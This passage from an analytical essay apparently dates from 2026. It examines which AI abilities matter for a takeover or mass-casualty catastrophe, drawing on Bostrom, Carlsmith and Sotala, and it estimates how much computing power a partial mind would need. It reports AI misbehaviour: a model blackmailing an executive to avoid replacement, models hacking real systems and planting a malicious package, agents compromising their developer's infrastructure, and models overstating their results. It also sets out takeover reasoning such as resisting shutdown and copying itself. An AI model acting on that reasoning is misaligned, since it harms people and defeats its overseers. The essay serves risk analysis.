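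Rivalry between AI systems could further reduce the abilities a system needs to be dangerous. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power if it acts today. A year of preparation would raise that to 30 per cent, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will have seized power by then. Waiting therefore gives it a 3 per cent chance, so it does better to act today. It will very likely fail, and it could kill a great many people in the attempt. Such a system must plan well enough to compare its chances, but it doesn't need the abilities that would make a takeover likely to succeed.

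### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

Bostrom picked out six abilities, which he called *superpowers*, that would matter most to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter, lists them with their uses. Sotala uses the term *crucial capabilities* for any abilities that would let a system do major damage, and he concentrates on three. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a similar list of tasks that bring power to anyone who does them very well.

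| Ability | Who lists it | Use | Functions it seems to draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Bostrom | Gaining the other abilities | Planning, learning, judging results |
| Strategy | Bostrom, Carlsmith | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Planning, lasting memory, acting on estimates of value, understanding people |
| Social manipulation | All three | Escaping control, winning support | Language, understanding people, remembering who has heard what |
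| Hacking | All three | Stealing money and computers | Language (including code), planning over several steps, learning how an unfamiliar system works |
| Research and engineering | Bostrom, Carlsmith | Weapons, surveillance | Planning, learning, judging results, and hands or hired help |
| Economic productivity | Bostrom | Paying for everything else | Depends on the business |
| Biological warfare | Sotala | Mass killing | Scientific knowledge, planning, and hands or hired help |

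Planning appears in most rows of the table, but no row requires face recognition, fear or guilt. Reading faces helps a con artist who works in person, but not one who works by email.

The three writers agree more about which abilities matter than about how good a system must be at them. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of the world combined. Carlsmith requires the system to outperform the best humans. Sotala sets no fixed level, because the skill needed depends on the opposition. For example, the skill an attacker needs to start a deadly epidemic depends on how well the world can stop one.

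Sotala thinks this also answers people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. To be dangerous, a system only has to be superhuman in the ones that would let it do damage. So even if AI's abilities stay uneven, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think they will, that is no reason to expect AI to be safe.

Bostrom imagined a system that has no rivals or internal conflicts, is patient, and takes care not to destroy itself. He argued that such a system could eventually take over much of the reachable universe with human-level intelligence, or with some sets of abilities that are strong in only a few areas. If he is right, a system needs outstanding abilities mainly to overcome opposition.

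The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence brings power so reliably. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans had no such effect. Bostrom also compared a supercomputer's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not govern them. Carlsmith says much the same about chimpanzees and mice. This is a good objection to using general cleverness to measure danger, but it has less force against a list of specific abilities such as hacking, persuasion and research, because elephants have none of them.

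### Carlsmith's three conditions

For a system to pose the kind of threat that worries him, Carlsmith requires three things:

1. *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today.
2. *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
3. *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

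AlphaZero meets the second condition but not the third, because it plans only about board games. A thermostat fails the second condition because it doesn't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also fails it, unless it writes the plan to achieve an objective. To meet the third, a system should be able to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it has to use that knowledge when it plans. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sometimes blackmailed an executive when it was about to be replaced showed at least a crude form of this.

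A system can meet Carlsmith's conditions without matching people in every ability, learning after its training, or having long-term goals, and it may consist of many smaller systems that work together. It could therefore lack most of the functions that Hendrycks and colleagues test. Carlsmith deliberately set the conditions low and accepts that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening. He knows of no level of capability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that there is one.

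Carlsmith included planning and strategic awareness because they determine whether a system resists attempts to stop it. A system that seeks power might copy itself elsewhere or mislead the people investigating it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does nothing deliberate to prevent the clean-up. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain such a system before it threatened humanity's whole future.

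That argument is reasonable when applied to human extinction, but weak when applied to Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, because that many people might die before anyone shut the system down.

### When a person does the planning

Carlsmith also assumes in his argument about containment that people will want to contain the harm, but some people may want to cause it. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It had no objectives or model of the world. People, most likely working for the American and Israeli governments, chose the target, collected the intelligence and decided when to strike.

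Someone who directs an AI system can likewise meet the second and third conditions, so the system needs to meet only the first. It could have poor memory and judgement if its user made up for both. It also wouldn't have to resist being switched off, because its user would resist for it.

The person and the machine together still meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, so he is right about the pair. But that doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know what to look for in a machine. If people can supply the planning, the danger may begin as soon as a machine becomes good enough at one harmful task, possibly years before any machine plans well.

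A human planner has drawbacks. One person can supervise only a limited number of systems at a time. People also need money and accomplices, may fear prison, and leave traces that police know how to follow. Most want to go on living in the world afterwards, which rules out some plans. If such a scheme succeeded completely, the person, not the AI, would hold the decisive strategic advantage.

### Can one strong ability make up for a weak one?

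A system acting for itself can't count on a human to plan for it. If it were brilliant at hacking and persuasion but very bad at planning, whether it could still take power would depend on how far those two abilities could make up for its poor planning.

Bostrom argued that a system able to improve its own intelligence has every other intellectual ability within its "indirect reach". For example, a system that is good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacks. In his takeover scenario, an AI first becomes good at improving itself and may use that skill to gain the other abilities he calls "superpowers". Only then does it make its long-term plan and begin to deceive people.

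Money might do the same job. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that was good only at trading shares. One worried that it would collect trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on building more general AI. Another pointed out that it could hire people to do what it couldn't. A third thought governments would stop it before then by closing the electronic markets and making anyone who wanted to buy shares appear in person and prove they were human.

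The opposing view is that the weakest necessary step limits overall progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes AI research as a process in which a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Researchers have to think up an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs and add what works to the main model. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has applied similar reasoning to the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. If half of their work was not coding, and each piece of code still needs that other work, even instant, free coding could at most double their output.

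The generalised mean that Fourati used for scoring AGI makes the disagreement exact. Give the system 10 for hacking, 10 for persuasion and 0.1 for planning, where 1 is the level of a competent professional. Its overall ability is then

((10ᵖ + 10ᵖ + 0.1ᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

and the value of p says how well the abilities substitute for one another. The last two columns show what happens if the system becomes ten times better at hacking, or ten times better at planning.

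| How the abilities combine | Overall ability | With hacking raised to 100 | With planning raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They substitute freely (p = 1) | 6.7 | 36.7 | 7.0 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| The weakest decides (p → −∞) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Depending on the row, the same three abilities make the system nearly seven times as capable as a professional or only a tenth as capable. In the top row, developers could make the system far more dangerous by improving what it already does well. In the bottom two rows, those improvements would have almost no effect, but a modest improvement in planning would make the system much more dangerous. A system like the ones in the bottom two rows could therefore look harmless for years and then become dangerous quite suddenly.

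Both sides can be partly right, because the formula describes a system at one moment, while Bostrom's argument is about how the system changes afterwards. He could accept that the weakest ability determines the overall score, so that the system starts at 0.1, and still expect it to use its strengths to repair the weakness.

Whether a system can repair a weak ability in this way depends on which ability is weak. A system that is good at AI research but bad at persuasion could train a more persuasive successor, since it doesn't have to persuade anyone to run an experiment. But research takes planning and judgement, so a system without them would lack the abilities it needs to make the repair.

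A system could hire people with skills it lacks, but it would still need enough judgement to assess their work. A company director who can't program can hire a programmer, but she needs some way to tell whether the program works. If she hires a second expert to check the first, she needs to know which one to believe. A rich system with poor judgement could hand all its decisions to a wise adviser, but then the adviser would be in charge.

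### AI research in 2026

Bostrom's argument treats AI research as especially important, and the leading companies now publish figures on how much of it their models can do. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by its research staff. The company said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

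OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, coding agents working without help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

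The agents' abilities are uneven. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, an agent would finish it unaided about 20 per cent of the time. The average of the two rates, 52 per cent, would greatly overstate the agent's ability to work alone.

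Researchers step in when an agent gets stuck. According to OpenAI's September figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at choosing goals.

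Even with these weaknesses, AI seems to be speeding up research a good deal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and measured progress with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

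METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. However, other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

These figures count against the strictest version of the bottleneck view, but they don't show that AI can do without judgement, because Anthropic's staff still choose the goals. The staff and AI together aren't missing any ability, and they have become much better at carrying out experiments, so both sides would expect a faster pace.

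The two sides disagree about how long the acceleration can continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but also that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the part most relevant to this dispute. At an earlier workshop, which Toner, Beers and colleagues describe in *When AI Builds AI*, some experts expected automated research to bring rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

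A better way to test a system that lacks judgement is to have it work without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are hard to interpret.

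Kirgis and colleagues' agent had shown the same combination of good engineering and poor judgement. On this evidence, an AI working alone in 2026 could run experiments very well and still discover little, and it was much closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

Bostrom's shortcut, in which a system uses its skill at AI research to build other skills, works only if the system can do research from beginning to end. Current models lack the judgement to do that, but the newest ones are improving quickly, and a company that wants to automate research has a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding it back. An AI company may well supply the missing judgement before any AI can develop it for itself.

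### Hacking in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. One model put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

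The models were good at breaking in but bad at working out where they were. In this case, that weakness helped cause the harm, because a model that understood its situation and cared about its instructions would have stopped. A missing function can therefore make a system more dangerous if it leaves the system's harmful abilities intact.

But if the models had been trying to gain power, the same weakness would have seriously handicapped them. A system that can't tell a test from the real world will eventually attack the wrong target, and one that doesn't try to hide what it's doing will attract attention early.

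On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which it was training AI agents after discovering that they had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. This supports Carlsmith's view that people can contain a system that doesn't fight to keep its power, but only modestly, because OpenAI owned the machines and could turn them off. A company would find it harder to shut down an outsider's AI that had entered its systems.

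Criminals have been using AI more deliberately. On 24 November the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought illicit access to better ones. The centre said that these were familiar kinds of attack, but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

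Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, though nobody knows how many.

Mediocre hacking skill was enough for these attacks, though Carlsmith's first condition requires an AI that outperforms the best human hackers. The AI was cheap and could work without rest, and many of the targets had poor defences. The criminals decided what they wanted and presumably knew how to turn stolen data into money. The attacks are therefore strong evidence that a system can do harm while a person supplies its goals and plans. They don't show a major strategic advantage, since none came anywhere near killing ten million people, and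 they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could take power for itself.

### Succeeding once and never failing

An attacker, unlike a ruler, can make up for a lack of skill by trying many times, because a failed break-in does it little harm. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any one company, an attacker that tries 300 companies has a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

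Suppose that an AI has taken power and later faces fifty threats to its rule, such as a revolt, a rival AI or a shortage of chips. Even if it has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is only 36 per cent. It has to handle every kind of threat well, because its opponents will look for the kind it handles worst. For example, a ruler who could stop any hacker but never noticed that his generals were unhappy would soon be overthrown by them.

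Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which exaggerates the contrast. One software update may protect all 300 companies at once, and a failed attack warns the others. A system that survives its first few threats may also learn from them or grow too strong to challenge.

Killing ten million people lies somewhere between the two cases. It takes only one success, but that success may depend on a long series of steps, and some failures would alert the police. A system might compensate for a weak ability by trying several plans, as long as nobody noticed the early attempts.

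A single strong ability is therefore a better warning sign of a catastrophe than of a takeover. Tracking AI systems' strongest abilities, and who has access to them, helps in assessing the risk of mass casualties. A system's weakest abilities are more informative about the risk of a lasting takeover by an AI acting alone.

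## How much computing power a partial mind would need to run

A machine that lacks some human functions may need less computing power than a whole mind, and the amount it needs affects who could run it. Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that governments could monitor an AI that needed thousands of high-end chips far more easily than one that ran on a gaming computer. The obvious estimate starts with the computing power of the whole brain and subtracts the share used by functions the machine could lack. The subtraction is simple, but plausible figures for the whole brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

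### Four ways to measure a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The **mechanistic method** estimates how much computation it would take to model the signals between brain cells.
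- The **functional method** takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up.
- The **limit method** uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling.
- The **communication method** compares how fast brains and computers move information around.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He relies most on the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

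These estimates give an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a bridge and counts the bricks in the only one nearby. That many bricks would be enough, but a better engineer might need only half.

### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called *spikes*, which pass from cell to cell through connections called *synapses*. The core of the mechanistic method is a multiplication:

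FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

- **Synapses.** The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.
- **Spikes per second.** Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Several earlier estimates assumed about 100, but spikes cost energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
- **FLOP per spike.** Carlsmith uses 1 to 100. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a set amount, which takes one addition. The higher figure leaves room for effects that change over time and for other complications.

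Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Middle values, such as 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike, give 10¹⁵.

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of about 10¹¹ neurons, this adds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range, though he calls it one of his largest uncertainties.

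The method could be badly wrong if it models the brain at the wrong level of detail. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100, a graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁹ per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

The estimate could also be too low. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One very detailed model of a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but he isn't a neuroscientist, and the experts he consulted disagreed.

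### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, used the functional method. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and robots already did something similar. It sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats each fibre as reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such report, so the retina's work comes to

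1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The second step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weaker one. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has made his own brain estimates, objected that the two tissues are built too differently for volume to be a fair guide. Carlsmith also considers scaling by mass, synapses and energy use. Depending on the measure, the brain is between a thousand and a million times the retina, so Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

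The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and respond when an expected flash doesn't come. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals in more detail suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, and therefore 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his own range is too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's work requires.

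Moravec had a program that could do the work of the retina but none that could do the work of the frontal lobes. He therefore had to assume that tissue used for reasoning does as much computing as the same amount of tissue used for seeing. He admits this in his essay *ripples and puddles*, writing that most of the brain is still a mystery but that its neurons all seem to work about as hard as the visual ones.

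The computing power saved by a partial mind depends heavily on whether the brain performs all its functions equally efficiently. If it does, a machine that only reasons saves computing power in proportion to the brain tissue it leaves out. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make seeing efficient and very little time to do the same for algebra. If the brain reasons wastefully, a machine could do the same reasoning with far less computing power than the brain uses.

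Moravec's essay gives good evidence that the brain uses more computation than some tasks need. A clerk adding up a column of figures uses abilities that evolved for picking berries and handling sticks, and has to suppress most of what the brain would otherwise be doing, such as noticing the smell of the ink. A few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator add faster and make fewer mistakes. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two large numbers in your head takes a great many neural spikes, while a computer can do it with one FLOP.

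Arithmetic is an extreme case, though. Moravec thought that common sense and creative work draw on much deeper processes, and he didn't know how little computing power a machine could need to do the same work without those processes. He thought an abstract program for humanlike intelligence might run on the computers of his day, but that even the most efficient one might need many times their power.

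Moravec tried to check his estimate with chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and the result would fit a brain capable of 10¹⁶ instructions per second just as well if the efficiency were one three-thousandth.

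Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If this job occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and a network would need 100 times as much computation to do it as well as people do, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the work, Carlsmith calls his figures for these two assumptions "very made-up".

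The remaining methods don't narrow the range much. *Landauer's principle* sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. However, the brain may not compute with anything like ordinary FLOP. Comparing the brain's internal communication with that of supercomputers gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while comparing it with that of a single V100 GPU gives 10¹⁴ or less. Carlsmith didn't check either comparison.

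### Subtracting the parts

Carlsmith takes his neuron counts from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues. They found about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, with 69 billion in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and about one billion elsewhere.

The cerebellum looks like the best part to leave out. It has 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and a few people live without one, though with impairments. If the computing power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, leaving out the cerebellum cuts it to a fifth.

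But most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny *granule cells*. There are about 50 billion of them, and each receives signals through only about five synapses. The cerebellum also has some 15 million *Purkinje cells*, which can receive 100,000 or so each. That makes

50 billion × 5 + 15 million × 100,000 ≈ 1.75 trillion synapses

or less than 2 per cent of the brain's 100 trillion or more. The count is rough, but the share would still be small if the true number were several times higher. The cerebellum also accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use.

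The next candidates are the parts of the cortex used for vision and movement. Byrnes puts the visual areas at 18 per cent of the cortex, while other estimates are closer to 30, depending on where one draws the boundary. The areas that mainly control movement probably take up under a tenth. Suppose, generously, that a machine could do without 40 per cent of the cortex, and that nearly all the remaining synapses are in the cortex and spread evenly across it.

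| What remains | Neurons | FLOP/s if cost follows neurons | FLOP/s if cost follows synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Without the cerebellum | 17 billion | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Also without the areas for vision and movement | 11 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

Which column is more accurate depends on whether passing signals through synapses takes more computation than working out when neurons fire. With mid-range assumptions, Carlsmith's method gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each, so dropping the cerebellum would save about 40 per cent of the total.

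Carlsmith doubts that leaving out parts of the brain would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of ten. His estimate has to cover every task that a brain can perform, and some of them, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy, probably need the cerebellum. He also finds it unlikely that evolution would have kept large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy but do nothing important. Neither argument rules out a reduction for a machine that doesn't need to do calligraphy, but his doubt that it would be tenfold still applies.

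The table probably overstates what a machine could save by omitting vision, because the brain's visual areas also handle other information. In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex respond both to pictures and to the animal's own movements. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys while showing them pictures. The pictures could explain more than 15 per cent of the variation in activity in only 166 of these neurons. Some of the unexplained variation may have been noise, but a developer who removed the whole area could also remove functions other than vision.

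People can lose more of the cortex than the parts left out in the table. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of it to stop severe seizures. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) followed 71 such patients and found that IQ had changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 who were tested both before and after surgery. But these patients had been seriously ill before the operation, so the result doesn't show that half a cortex works as well as a healthy whole one. Even if it did, the computing power needed would fall only by about half.

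### A tenth of a brain

If a dangerous machine needed only a tenth of the brain, by whatever measure, it would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵. That reduction of one *order of magnitude*, or factor of ten, is small compared with the uncertainty about the whole brain, for which Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, can perform up to about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central figure, a whole mind would need a dozen of these cards, and a tenth of a mind would need just over one. But his range for a whole mind runs from an eighth of a card to 1,200 cards, and for a tenth of a mind it runs from about an eightieth of a card to 120. A better estimate for the whole brain would therefore help much more than a list of functions to omit in determining whether a dangerous AI could run on a gaming computer.

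To cut the required computing power by a factor of 10,000 just by leaving out brain tissue, a developer would have to keep only one neuron in 10,000. That would leave 8.6 million neurons, about an eighth as many as a mouse has.

A tenfold reduction in the computing power a machine needs still matters for forecasting when it could be built. Moravec reported that computers were doubling in performance every year in the late 1990s, having doubled every two years for decades after the war. At the faster rate, a tenfold reduction brings the machine forward by a little over three years, and at the slower rate by nearly seven. These figures assume that a lack of computing power is what delays the machine. If developers are still looking for the right software, reducing the computing power needed may not bring it forward at all.

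A substitute for a missing function uses some of the computing power saved by leaving that function out, but sometimes very little. A machine with no visual cortex could run the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 ten times a second using a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. It would see much less than a person does, because naming the main object in a picture is only a small part of vision.

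### Byrnes and the gaming computer

Byrnes's guess that dropping irrelevant processing saves a factor of about two is close to the table's figure for synapses. He expects much more from better methods. His estimate starts from Carlsmith's and revises it downwards:

1. The brain has nearer 10¹⁴ synapses than 10¹⁵, and the average firing rate is nearer 0.1 than 1. That leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second.
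2. One FLOP per spike is enough.
3. A programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same method directly for a computer chip, instead of simulating neurons that carry it out. That might save another factor of 100.

Byrnes's calculation gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, and he calls 10¹⁴ "a very conservative upper bound". In 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that, after a few years of software improvements, a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much higher median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after the first one.

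Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the factor of 100, but he offers an analogy with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011 a programmer who wanted to imitate the console perfectly had trouble getting his program to run at full speed on a computer a thousand times faster. Less faithful programs had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz computers. Copying what a machine does can therefore take less than a hundredth of the computing power needed to copy how it does it. But the programmers had a working console and knew a great deal about its design, while nobody yet knows which details of the brain are safe to ignore.

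Byrnes would also leave out the cerebellum, but for a different reason. He thinks it exists mainly to make up for slow nerve signals, a problem that computer chips don't have. If he is right, a machine without one would lose no function.

Jacob Cannell, who defends the view that the brain is a general learning machine, objected that an RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers. Most pairs of neurons aren't connected, so a grid that represented them would consist mostly of zeros. Cannell estimated that running a brain model this way would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He added that memory would be an even tighter limit, because the card can't fetch numbers nearly as fast as it can multiply them. He estimated that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 cards.

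Byrnes replied that the brain has far more synapses than bits of knowledge. He guessed that an adult's knowledge would fit into about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10¹¹ bits, within the range Turing gave for the brain's storage. An RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second. Cannell answered that compressed information takes more computation to use, so saving memory would increase the number of FLOP needed.

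Byrnes later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He didn't think the change affected his conclusion. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of onboard memory, so if the true figure is near the new limit, one card could not hold that much data at once.

### Insects, crows and a chip from 1982

Christiano suggested that a crow-sized mind could beat people at science, which would imply a larger reduction in computing power. He based this on chess, which people once thought used the whole of human intelligence, until programs smaller than an insect's brain beat them at it. He said that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

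Byrnes checked Christiano's claim about chess and found it plausible. He thinks a network like AlphaZero's needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. But this comparison leaves out how much computation each one does. AlphaZero ran its network on tens of thousands of positions a second, which takes at least 10¹² FLOP/s. A bee has about a million neurons, and Carlsmith's method puts its brain at roughly 10⁸ to 10¹² FLOP/s. A program that examined fewer positions could still beat nearly everyone, so Christiano may be right about computation too, but the margin is smaller than it looks from the parameter count.

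A better objection is that chess is a closed problem. The rules never change, the player can see the whole position, and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. A scientist has to choose a question, may wait months for an experiment to finish, and can't always tell whether the result means anything. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble with these parts of the work. A small program's success at chess is therefore weak evidence that a small program could do science.

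A raven, the largest member of the crow family, has about two billion neurons, a fortieth of the human number. If each takes as much computation to imitate as a human neuron, a raven-sized mind would need 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fortieth of the human figure of 10¹⁵. That is still within Carlsmith's range for the whole human brain, so most of Christiano's saving would have to come from the design rather than the smaller number of neurons.

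Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources nearly as efficiently as possible. This is consistent with his remark about crows, because a machine for one kind of work may need very little computation even if a machine that must do everything a person can do needs roughly as much as a whole brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence that ran at human speed on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. The program might have "less fine motor control", he added, "or maybe not, I don't know". He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got such a program to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks that might take them hundreds of years.

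Byrnes could find no written argument for these claims, and he repeats someone else's objection to them. Processing video as it arrives takes a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has about nine million pixels a second. Intel's versions of the 286 ran at no more than 12.5 million cycles a second, so they could barely read each pixel, let alone recognise anything.

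A blind machine avoids this objection, so the missing function matters here. But Byrnes's other objection, about memory, still applies. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects this is too little to hold what a person knows about the world. The chip is also too slow to work out the missing facts each time it needs them.

The 286 could perform a few million simple instructions per second, hundreds of millions of times fewer than Carlsmith's central figure. Leaving out motor control, or even the whole cerebellum, would close very little of that gap. Yudkowsky's claim is about how much better software could become, which no one can test without writing that software.

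### What current models use

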